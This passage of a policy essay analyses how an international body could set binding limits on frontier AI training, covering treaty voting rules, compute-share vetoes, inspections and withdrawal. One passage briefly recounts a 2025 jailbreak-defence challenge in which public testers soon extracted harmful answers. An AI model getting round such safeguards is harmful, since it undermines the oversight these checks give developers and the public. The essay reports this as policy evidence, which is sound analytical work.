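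i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces the procedure, which is in Article VIII. A proposed amendment circulates for at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it. Every party to the convention may vote there, even if it does not belong to the IMO. Adoption takes two thirds of those present and voting, with at least a third of all parties in the room. In a convention with 150 parties, 50 would make a quorum and 34 votes could adopt the amendment. It then counts as accepted after two years, or after another period of at least one year that the committee sets by a two-thirds vote. Two kinds of opposition can stop it: objections from more than a third of the parties (51 of the 150), or from parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise the amendment enters into force six months later for everyone except the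 objectors.

A rule can enter into force no sooner than about 18 months after its adoption. Governments came close to this minimum after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In December 2002 they adopted a security code for ships and ports that required security assessments and plans, and it entered into force on 1 July 2004.

Tacit acceptance covers only the technical part of SOLAS. Amendments to the convention's articles and to the first chapter of its annex still need express acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and they bind only the states that accept them. An AI treaty could make the same division by putting compute thresholds and test methods in an annex and the body's powers in the main text.

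The tonnage rule would be harder to copy. In shipping, it protects the states with the most at stake without letting any of them block an amendment alone, because no state has half of the world's merchant fleet. If an AI treaty counted computing power instead of tonnage, the United States could block any amendment by itself, but China could not. China would presumably refuse such a rule, and the United States might refuse a treaty without it.

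### Adjustments under the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gives its parties a stronger collective power. Under Article 2(9), they can tighten the limits on a listed chemical through decisions called adjustments, which bind every party, including those that voted against them. Adjustments draw on regular assessments by expert panels, and a proposal must circulate for six months before the meeting. The parties must first seek consensus. If that fails, they can adopt an adjustment with the votes of two thirds of those present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. It normally takes effect six months after the parties receive notice.

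In September 2007 the parties used this power to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a family of refrigerants, without any country having to ratify the change. Developed countries had to end nearly all production and consumption by 2020 instead of 2030, and developing countries by 2030 instead of 2040.

The power does not extend to new chemicals. When governments wanted to limit HFCs, which replaced the older refrigerants but warm the climate, they had to negotiate the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which binds only the states that ratify it. Under an AI treaty with the same rules, lowering a compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP would be an adjustment, but a new limit on research into training algorithms would need an amendment.

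This arrangement suits compute thresholds because states would know at the outset which number might change and on what evidence. But the parties to the Montreal Protocol have in practice made their adjustments by consensus, so the treaty's history provides no evidence of how a large state would behave after losing a vote on something it considered vital.

### The Security Council and the European Union

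Article 25 of the UN Charter gives the Security Council the power to bind every UN member. The council used this power in April 2004 in Resolution 1540, which required all states to adopt and enforce laws prohibiting non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution applied to more than 190 states, though only the council's fifteen members voted on it.

The UN Security Council could in principle order every state to license large training runs, if it first determined that unlicensed training threatened international peace. Nine members would have to vote in favour, with no veto from a permanent member. Because the United States and China can each veto a resolution, any that passed would probably restrict other countries more than those two.

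The European Union goes further than any of these bodies because its regulations can bind companies directly, without a national statute. The AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, required the approval of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, which means at least 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Such a regulation also binds governments that did not vote for it.

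Duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover American and Chinese developers that offer models in the EU. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, unless the Parliament or the member governments object within a set period.

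This is the nearest thing in force to an international body with binding power over frontier developers. But its strongest sanctions concern access to the European market, so a developer that stays out of that market can train whatever its own government allows. The political conditions are also hard to reproduce, because EU members had accepted a shared court, and that shared law overrides national law, decades before anyone proposed an AI Act. Even so, Chatham House, the London policy institute, reports that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the requirements for the models underlying other AI products. It adds that the EU's ability to set rules that other countries copy has yet to extend to AI.

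### A standards body without a treaty

The international agencies for aviation and shipping each needed a founding treaty, which took years to take effect. Governments signed the Chicago Convention in December 1944, and the aviation agency, ICAO, came into existence in April 1947. The shipping agency's convention dates from 1948, but the agency did not start until 1958.

In a *Foreign Affairs* article of 3 December, Robert Trager (2026), who also led the 2023 proposal to certify states, proposes a quicker way, in which governments set up a standards body through a summit or ministerial declaration. He thinks they could do this within months, but sees little hope at present that Washington and Beijing will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development.

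His precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, backed by the French and American leaders. It began with 16 members and now has 40. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its 40 Recommendations, according to RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026). The FATF still has no founding treaty. It operates under a mandate from its members' ministers that expressly creates no legal rights or obligations, and its Recommendations do not bind states in international law. States follow them largely because being on the FATF's public lists of deficient countries is expensive.

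The AI body would adopt standards, and its members would write them into national law. The standards could prohibit models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require companies to accept outside monitoring and safety evaluations. They could also require that AI systems build their successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop the process. As in the 2023 plan by Trager and colleagues, the body would certify states, which would inspect companies themselves. Members would trade AI technology only with certified states. For example, the Netherlands could withhold its chip-printing machines from uncertified states, and South Korea could withhold its memory chips.

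The newer article adds a quick way to found the body and some sources of evidence. The companies that supply computing power to frontier developers would provide data, and leading developers would share information by agreement. Trager argues that the adoption of a standard is easy to check because laws are public, so the body could look up whether the United States requires companies to report incidents. It is much harder to establish from outside whether anybody obeys the law.

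Shlomit Wagman, who spent years designing and evaluating the Task Force's standards, makes the same comparison in Fortune (2026). She says the system changed behaviour on a large scale without decades of ratification because it placed obligations on both governments and banks, across a coalition wide enough to make evasion costly.

The Task Force can write rules quickly. It adopted standards on terrorist financing within weeks of 11 September 2001, well before the shipping agency had its security code. Turning a standard into law can take much longer. Under Task Force rules, banks must pass on the names of sender and recipient with each transfer, and in June 2019 the Task Force extended this requirement to cryptocurrency exchanges. The EU's version became binding on exchanges at the end of 2024, five and a half years later.

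It is also unclear who would make the declaration. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus 2025) points out that the G7's 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety", and China is not a G7 member. China joined the Task Force only in 2007, 18 years after it was founded. That delay was tolerable for a financial body, but an AI body without China would leave out one of the two countries that matter most. Trager expects both countries to join, especially if their trading partners do.

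### From a vote to a developer's duty in the United States

Suppose the United States had joined an AI treaty, and the treaty's council voted to lower the licensing threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. An American company planning a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need to know whether the vote applied to it.

A body's power to make binding rules in the United States depends partly on how the country joined. Presidents have long made most international agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote that the Constitution requires for treaties. A congressional-executive agreement needs only a simple majority in both houses, while a sole executive agreement relies on the president's own powers and existing law. A sole executive agreement can bind the country internationally, but it is a weak basis for new duties on companies, and the next president can usually end it. The United States has joined and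 left the Paris climate agreement twice, each time without a Senate vote.

The Senate's consent to a treaty would not guarantee that American courts would enforce the body's rules. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that American courts could not enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice without legislation, even though the UN Charter obliged the United States to obey it. A rule made by a treaty body faces a further difficulty because the Senate never reviewed it.

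The closest case is *NRDC v. EPA*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 2006. It concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing it by 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical. The parties allowed the United States about 8,900 tonnes for that year, of which about 7,700 could be newly produced or imported. They had also decided that countries should permit new production only where existing stocks were insufficient. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted these totals in a rule. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the agency should have allowed less new production because American companies held large stocks.

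The court rejected the challenge, holding that the parties' later decisions were political commitments between governments. Other countries could pursue these commitments through diplomacy, but American judges could not enforce them. If the decisions were law, the court reasoned, Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body, or the treaty would have changed without the Senate's consent. Either would raise serious constitutional problems, so the court read the statute to avoid them.

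The Protocol describes adjustments as binding, but the dispute was about decisions on exemptions, which it does not describe that way. A court might give an adjustment more weight, but the constitutional concern would be much the same. The council's vote alone would therefore probably change nothing for the company with the planned run.

Congress can fix this in advance, and for ozone it largely did. The Clean Air Act instructs the EPA to speed up its phase-out schedule if the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopt a faster one. An international vote therefore leads the EPA to propose a rule, take public comments and issue a final version that companies must obey and can challenge in court. After the parties brought forward the HCFC phase-out in September 2007, the EPA issued its main rule in December 2009, just before the first tighter limit took effect.

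An AI statute on this pattern would name an agency, require licences for training above the treaty's threshold, and require the agency to follow later changes. Without such a statute, the executive has only partial substitutes, such as export-control law. The Commerce Department used that law in June 2026 to restrict foreigners' access to Anthropic's models, but it governs who may receive a technology and does not require a licence to train a model in the United States.

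A standard from a body like the Task Force would need the same final steps. For an American developer, the choice between a treaty and a summit declaration matters less than whether Congress has passed a law. The choice matters more between governments, because they would have legal grounds to respond only if another party broke a binding rule.

### How China gives effect to a treaty

In China the State Council, the central government, negotiates treaties, and the Standing Committee of the national legislature decides whether to ratify the important ones. The constitution does not specify where treaties rank in domestic law. Some statutes give treaties priority in the fields those statutes cover, and a 2023 law on foreign relations requires the state to take appropriate measures to implement treaties. Courts apply some commercial treaties directly, but in 2002 the Supreme People's Court instructed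 judges to apply the Chinese legislation that implements World Trade Organization rules, not the rules themselves.

China would mainly use regulation to turn an international AI rule into domestic law. To carry out the Montreal Protocol, the State Council issued rules in 2010 that set up quotas for producing and using ozone-depleting chemicals. It could issue similar rules for training runs without having to win over an independent legislature or fear a constitutional challenge, so China could probably adopt such a rule faster than the United States could. But outsiders would find it harder to learn whether officials applied it, because no Chinese equivalent of the Natural Resources Defense Council could freely sue the government and force it to release records.

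### Should states grant binding power?

The case for giving an international body binding power over frontier training has four premises:

1. The danger crosses borders.
2. Voluntary promises fail when developers and states compete.
3. States can agree on a rule-maker.
4. The rule-maker will act well.

States need an international body with binding powers over frontier AI training only if the risks cross borders and voluntary commitments do not hold. Even then, the need would not justify trying to create one unless states could agree on it and it would govern reasonably well.

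After the Hugging Face break-in, it is hard to deny that harm from AI can cross borders. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) gives another example, in which researchers at a small American drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours, including known nerve agents. Such a method would be as useful in one country as in another.

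A problem that crosses borders may still have a national solution. Chatham House observes that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies through an international agreement when it could regulate them at home. Since most of the computing power is American, a strict American law would cover most frontier training. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that a treaty cannot count and cap AI like missiles, because AI is a general-purpose capability. They think the United States should deny advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China and its allies, and develop AI as fast as it can.

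This policy is temporary, by its proponents' own account. They cite estimates that the West's control over these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years, and think ten years is achievable only with proper policies. The policy also does nothing about accidents at American companies, which were responsible for the worst incidents of 2026. A national law would help with those, but the United States would have to accept limits that its rivals had not.

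Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that self-regulation by companies fails when the rewards of a harmful action outweigh the disapproval it attracts. They note that after the success of ChatGPT, Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted in language models. In their analysis, national standards can work for the use of AI but are weaker where states race to develop it, because each state fears that the others will lower their standards. In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, LaForge and Orr (2026) also consider voluntary industry commitments insufficient.

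Dodge and Hochberg reply that treaties fail under competition too. Germany openly violated the Treaty of Versailles, and the other parties lacked the will to respond. The Soviet Union repeatedly broke arms agreements. They predict that China would sign an AI treaty in order to cheat, knowing that American law would hold American companies to it. They also think inspectors could not verify compliance, since the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

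The historical cases are serious evidence that a binding rule achieves little without a credible response to violations. The claim about American law is weaker, because *NRDC v. EPA* suggests that American courts would not enforce a treaty body's later rules unless Congress had told an agency to adopt them, and Congress could make that duty depend on Chinese compliance. The brief and the phishing campaign are an argument against policing how people use a model, whereas a limit on training would apply to large computations in large data centres. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with access to data centres, staff and digital information could make an unapproved run extremely hard to hide.

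Dodge and Hochberg cite smuggled chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought restricted chips through cloud services, as signs that a treaty would be unenforceable, but their own proposal relies on stricter controls over the same chips and services. If a government can track hardware well enough to deny it to a rival, it can probably track it well enough to help verify a treaty.

None of this requires the two governments to trust each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) calls for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust. *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends leaving binding rules aside for now and holding a technical exchange on testing and risk reduction, separate from disputes over export controls. This is closer to what the two governments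 have started. Such an exchange could improve testing, but it would give neither side a reason to forgo a profitable training run.

The weakest of the four premises at present is that states can agree on a rule-maker. Chatham House judges enforceable agreements politically untenable for both leading powers, because the United States prefers to shield its industry from regulation and China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training processes. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The IAEA's inspections apply largely to regional powers, and great powers have not accepted anything as intrusive. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the only multilateral arrangement with a strong record is non-proliferation combined with norms of use, in which the leading states keep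 the technology and prevent others from acquiring it.

Industry could replace most of the chemicals banned under the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, at an acceptable cost. Methyl bromide was harder to replace in some crops, and the United States sought and received exemptions for those uses. Frontier AI has no substitute, so the protocol's success is weaker evidence that a limit on training would work than its voting rules might suggest.

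A body may be able to get narrower powers. At Chicago in 1944, Britain wanted an international authority to allocate air routes and regulate fares, and the United States refused. According to the Regroup Playbook essay, the delegates still agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences, and left landing rights to bilateral deals. A similar agreement on AI might give a body power over test methods and incident reports, and leave chip exports and the pace of development to others. This would be useful, but it would not let the body halt a training run.

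Governments have begun to suggest legal forms. At the UN General Assembly in September, Türkiye proposed a UN convention on AI and Singapore proposed a framework convention. More than 30 countries now support the Finnish and Norwegian call. LaForge and Orr propose that middle-sized powers make access to their combined markets conditional on testing and independent audits, which would put more pressure on developers than one such country could alone. Chatham House expects a durable system only after a crisis has made inaction worse than coordination. If so, there is a case for having a text ready beforehand. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

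A body might govern badly even if states agreed to create it. Dodge and Hochberg see China's World AI Cooperation Organization as an attempt to write rules in Beijing's favour. They also cite Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology and occasionally helped states towards nuclear weapons. Chatham House worries that consensus among UN members produces the weakest text everyone can accept, and that regulators lack the means to judge what they regulate. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million for two years, less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a dilemma over timing, since early rules may address the wrong risks and late ones arrive after the technology has spread.

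National regulators also lack expertise, so the shortage is a reason to pay for more experts at either level. The fear of misuse is a stronger objection, and existing treaties address it by delegating only limited powers. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on listed chemicals but can't add new ones by a vote, and the shipping committee can't rewrite the main articles of SOLAS on its own. If an AI body's only binding power was to move a compute threshold within a range fixed by treaty, a bad decision could do limited damage, but the body could do little about dangers that such a threshold doesn't capture.

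## Who decides, how limits are changed and how the agreement ends

A treaty that lets a body change a compute threshold must also specify who can change it, by what vote, and when the limit ends. Governments that agree on the threshold could still create very different bodies, because the voting rule determines which governments can block the others.

### Assembly, council, staff and appeal panel

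Most treaty bodies divide their work among an assembly of all members, a smaller council, and a permanent technical staff, or secretariat. Drafters of AI agreements have borrowed heavily from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 members. *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes the conference of all parties the OPCW's principal organ. When members disagree on a matter of substance, the chair allows 24 hours to seek consensus, after which two thirds of those present and voting can decide. A council of 41 states oversees the work between conferences, and the secretariat employs the inspectors.

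Treaties normally list an assembly's powers, but the Institut de Droit International's *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty* (2023) notes that some leave them open-ended. The London Convention, which restricts the dumping of waste at sea, lets its parties consider "any additional action that may be required". Under similar wording, the members of an AI treaty would soon argue about whether the assembly could extend a limit on training to the use of finished models.

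An AI body could split its decisions along the same lines. Governments should set the compute threshold, because it determines which countries' developers have to comply with the rules. The assembly could fix a permitted range, and the council could move the threshold within it when the staff proposed a change. Approving a single run is closer to a safety inspector's job, because it requires a quick judgement on confidential code, and delegates from rival governments may want to refuse a run for reasons unrelated to safety.

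If the staff refuse a run, the developer's government needs someone else to review the decision. A small panel of lawyers and engineers could do this, with power to overturn a refusal only if the staff had misapplied the rules. The run would stay on hold during the review, so the panel would need to decide within weeks.

How the panel is appointed matters as much as its powers. World Trade Organization members appoint its appeal judges by consensus, and the United States has used this to block every new appointment since 2017, leaving the appeal body with too few judges to hear a case since December 2019. Adding appeals to an existing treaty is also difficult. The convention behind ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, rules out appeals, but governments working outside ICSID have drafted a statute for an appeals tribunal. ICSID (2026) has published notes for states that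 may want to change the convention among themselves to use the tribunal, but takes no position on whether the law allows this. An AI treaty would do better to create the panel at the start and let a majority choose its members.

### Councils of two, fifteen and thirty-five

Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council of the United States and China governs without an assembly and can admit other members if both countries agree. The council adopts the budget, which its members pay, and appoints the head of the technical staff. The council can act only by consensus, but either member alone can veto the staff's decisions, including changes to compute thresholds.

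The two governments could also amend the treaty for everyone. The council must send a proposed amendment to all parties and explain it, but the amendment takes effect as soon as the council's members agree. Other parties may make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote on changes to their own obligations.

Founding states have settled for less than this. Under the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests (text in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, 1963), an amendment needed approval from a majority of all parties, including the three founders (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain), and then ratification by a similar majority. Any founder could therefore block a change, but the three could not impose one on their own. In 1991 other parties held a conference on extending the ban to underground tests, but American and British opposition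 was enough to defeat the idea.

Disputes under the MIRI draft also end with the council. A government accused of cheating has five days to explain itself. If the council then finds a violation, it may call for sanctions or require the offender to give up AI hardware. Such a finding appears to need consensus, so the United States and China could each veto one against itself. If the two of them condemned a smaller state, it would have no panel to appeal to.

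The draft treaty published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets up a more conventional agency. Article III provides for a conference, in which every party has one vote, and a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have permanent seats on the council but no veto, and the conference elects the other ten members for two-year terms. If the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority decides. With all members present, eight governments could lower a training threshold even if the United States and China both voted against it, whereas in the later MIRI draft those two countries have all the votes.

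The two-member council proposed by Scher and colleagues only slightly resembles the IAEA's Board of Governors, which they say it emulates. The Board has 35 members and no vetoes, and it takes most decisions by simple majority. In June 2025 it voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations. The outgoing Board designates 13 of the next Board's members, choosing the states most advanced in nuclear technology worldwide and in their regions, and the IAEA's general conference elects the other 22. An AI council chosen this way would include the United States and China without naming them in the treaty, and would make room for another country that caught up.

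### A vote to start an inspection or a vote to stop one

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site in another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council's 41 members vote within 12 hours to stop it. Stopping it takes 31 votes, so the inspection proceeds if 11 members abstain or stay away.

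Inspections would be easier to block if the rule were reversed and the council had to approve them. The OPCW's guide to its *Executive Council* gives the usual majority for matters of substance as two thirds. At that threshold, the state demanding an inspection would need 28 of the 41 votes, and 14 abstentions would defeat it. Many governments would rather not offend a powerful state, and their abstentions, which help the inspectors under the convention, would instead protect the suspected state.

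Scher and colleagues base their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but require the council to approve each one by consensus. Once the council approves, the suspected state must grant access within 24 hours. Each party would have to accept up to 20 inspections a year, yet the United States or China could block all 20 by withholding its vote. The draft relies more on routine monitoring of declared data centres and on national intelligence services. But challenge inspections are most useful at undeclared sites, and either power could keep inspectors out of any on its territory. The book's treaty requires a majority vote to start an inspection. That is harder to obtain than approval under the chemical weapons rule, but it gives no single state a veto.

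The chemical weapons rule has weaknesses in practice. No state demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The United States accepted the rule when it ratified the convention in 1997, but a 1998 American statute lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Congress might well attach the same exception to an AI treaty. Inspectors would then depend on the president's consent, regardless of the council's voting rule.

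### Who could block a new threshold

The countries with the most computing power will want more influence over thresholds than one vote each would give them. Suppose an AI body has 90 members, including all 27 EU states, and adopts new thresholds by tacit acceptance, meaning that a change takes effect unless enough members object. Objections from a third of the members, or from members that together hold half of the world's AI compute, would be enough to block it.

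Estimates of the shares vary. Colin Kahl, in a 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, puts American companies at roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies at about 10%. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, gives 75% and 15%, the same as the UN panel's estimate. With Kahl's figures, 5% for the EU and 15% for everyone else, the objections would work out as follows:

| Who objects | Members (30 needed) | Share of compute (50% needed) | Result |
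|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 1 | 70% | Blocked |
| China alone | 1 | 10% | Adopted |
| China and all EU states | 28 | 15% | Adopted |
| All EU states and three small countries | 30 | About 5% | Blocked |
| Everyone except the United States | 89 | 30% | Blocked, by number of members only |

The United States could block any new threshold alone. China would need 29 other governments to join it, which is difficult but conceivable, given that 29 countries signed the agreement for its World AI Cooperation Organization in July. The European Union would need only three allies if its members objected together. The EU guards this kind of influence in other negotiations. KEI's *Voting rights in treaties* (2024) reports that EU negotiators threatened to walk out of pandemic agreement talks over a proposal to count only the votes of accredited parties that were present.

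An American veto would probably last, because the United States is likely to keep most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* expects the Chinese chipmaker Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 China will hold about 15% of AI compute, Europe 5% and other countries 11%, leaving the United States with 69%.

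One remedy would be to raise the share of the world's compute needed to block a change from half to 75%. The United States would then lose its veto under Kahl's estimate but keep it under the bank's, so the countries would fight over the statistics. A cap on each state's weight would work better. If no state could count for more than 25 points, the weights would be 25 for the United States, 10 for China, 5 for the EU and 15 for the rest. Half of that total of 55 is 27.5, so the United States would need allies with 2.5 more points to block a change, and the other countries together could block one with their 30. China would gain little, since it would still need most of the countries other than the United States.

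The body would also have to define what it was counting. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the company that owns them, regardless of where they are or who rents them, and leaves out chips smuggled into China. Under that method, an American company's data centre in Malaysia would add to the American share, but it would add to Malaysia's if the treaty counted chips by location. The total is also growing quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a register one year out of date would miss about 70% of current capacity.

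A government with a veto over threshold changes could loosen the rules simply by blocking every update. The MIRI draft assumes that training efficiency triples each year, so leaving a threshold unchanged for two years would have the same effect as raising it ninefold.

### Small councils and large ones

Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because fewer governments would have to agree to rule changes. They also argue that the United States and China would dominate any realistic treaty, whatever its voting rules. Both claims are plausible, but a council of two works quickly only while both members cooperate. The United States and Russia were the only parties to New START, the last treaty that limited their nuclear arsenals. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of non-compliance.

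The larger problem for other countries is that the agreement would entrench the two leading powers, which could change the limits or let the staff exempt particular runs while everyone else gave up frontier training, perhaps for decades. Countries that supply essential machinery and memory chips could reasonably ask for a vote in return. Scher and colleagues allow for this by leaving the council's eventual membership to negotiation, but new members would also get vetoes, making consensus harder to reach.

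The OPCW's record suggests that a large body can act in time. The International Peace Institute (2017) notes that the organisation can deploy an investigation of alleged chemical weapons use in under 24 hours, because its inspectorate already has the staff and money. Governments agreed to such investigations in the treaty, so they don't have to negotiate each one.

Votes among all the members are slower, but they can overcome a great power's opposition. In November 2017, Russian vetoes in the UN Security Council ended the work of a team that identified those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia has no veto in the OPCW, and in June 2018 a British-led proposal to create a new team there easily won the two-thirds majority it needed, according to The Moscow Times (2018). That November, members rejected a Russian and Chinese challenge to the decision by 82 votes to 30. Five years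 later they voted Russia off the OPCW's council for the first time. These votes did not make Russia comply with the OPCW's decisions, however, and the Washington think tank FDD (2024) complained that members had still not imposed consequences on Russia for its own use of chemical weapons.

On this evidence, a council of 15 to 35 members would be fast enough if the treaty let the staff act first and required a council vote to stop them. The United States and China would still refuse to let eight other governments set their training limits. A compromise would give each country a veto over amendments and thresholds, as the 1963 founders had over amendments, but no veto over inspections or individual runs. A new threshold could also require the support of a majority of the other members, so that the two countries could not impose one by themselves.

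### When the limits should end

Drafters have paid less attention to how a treaty's limits should end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers this question for an agreement between China and the NATO states that caps training compute. Finke assumes that some countries stay outside the agreement and that no party can switch off another's chips, so the parties comply mainly to protect their reputations. A relaxation condition is one that loosens or ends the limits once it is met.

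Finke reviews eight treaties and regimes: the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the Washington Naval Treaty, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris climate agreement, and the ozone treaties. None specifies a test for deciding that its purpose has been achieved and its restrictions can end. Their clauses instead cover time limits and early withdrawal. START, for instance, had a 15-year term with five-year extensions. Under the Washington treaty of 1922, which limited warships, one party's notice ended the agreement for everyone. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later.

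Finke then grades seven ways of ending the limits against four criteria. Accuracy is how well the condition for ending them tracks the real fall in risk, even when companies try to satisfy only its wording. Verifiability is whether all parties can tell that the condition has been met. Sovereignty is how much freedom states keep to change their minds, and precedent is how well similar clauses have worked before.

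| Way of ending the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint worldwide AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Expiry on a fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
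| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These grades are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. Finke rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, but acknowledges that it can be unclear whether to blame an AI system or its user. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits in place could cause more incidents, and a period without incidents under a training cap would be little evidence of what would happen without one. With a global project, a state whose membership was essential could keep the limits in force by refusing to join.

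Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that the parties fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Only progress in preparedness scores high for accuracy. Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with harms such as cyberattacks and mass unemployment. A council of experts could judge this progress, but governments might weigh unemployment against the loss of control over AI quite differently from the experts, and would hesitate to be bound by their verdict.

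A concrete test would leave less to judgement, but developers could pass it without being safe. Finke's example is a set of defences that Anthropic tested in 2025 against attempts to extract harmful answers. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. After Anthropic opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the private test would have loosened its limits too soon.

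Because no condition is ready to use, Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. If the parties can't agree on the conditions by the end, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. The idea of deferring some terms comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research before they had agreed on limits. Finke would impose the limits immediately and defer only the conditions for ending them.

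This is a sensible way to start negotiations, but it favours the most impatient party. A government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait. Finke suggests that the agreement of a chosen group of signatories might be enough to move to the next phase, which would prevent one small state from doing this, but not the United States or China. The MIRI draft instead lasts indefinitely, and both council members have to agree before the limits can loosen, so the more cautious of the two would decide.

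A fixed compute cap would also become less effective over five years. At the same threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the end would achieve what took 243 times as much computation, or 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at the beginning. Finke accepts that a cap alone would not pause AI development. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into algorithms. They think a five-year halt might substantially reduce the risk but might still be too short.

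### Withdrawal and the case of North Korea

Finke includes a right to withdraw mainly because a country outside the agreement might start to catch up. The four-month notice period matches the fastest construction time for a frontier data centre so far, which would let the parties respond before an outsider overtook them. In a sample of 86 international agreements, 28% had notice periods of four months or less. If no outsider could compete, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

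The MIRI draft and Article XV of the treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both require 12 months' notice of withdrawal. Both let a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests", a formula familiar from arms control. Article X of the NPT uses the same formula but requires three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council (Finke gives the period as six months).

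North Korea is the only state that has used Article X. In February 1993 the IAEA's Board demanded access to two sites where it suspected North Korea of hiding evidence of plutonium production. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice, citing American hostility and an IAEA resolution, and claimed that only one day of the three-month notice period remained. Many parties have never accepted the withdrawal as valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

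An AI treaty with the same clause would be open to the same manoeuvre. Each state decides for itself whether events are extraordinary, so it could cite an unwelcome inspection as its reason to leave. Drafters could easily close the one-day loophole by requiring a state that suspends its notice to start the full period again. Preventing a state from building capacity as a member and using it after leaving is harder. North Korea left with a reactor and plutonium, and took almost four more years to test a weapon. A state that left an AI treaty with its data centres intact could finish a large training run in weeks.

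Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring a departing state to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment during the 12-month notice period. That would give the other members time to act against a small country that refused. Finke's plan would give them only four months, though a shorter notice period is better for a member that needs to respond to an outsider. Neither period would be long enough if the United States withdrew and kept its chips. The remaining parties could not take away its share of the world's AI compute, about 70%, and would have to decide whether to keep limiting their own training.

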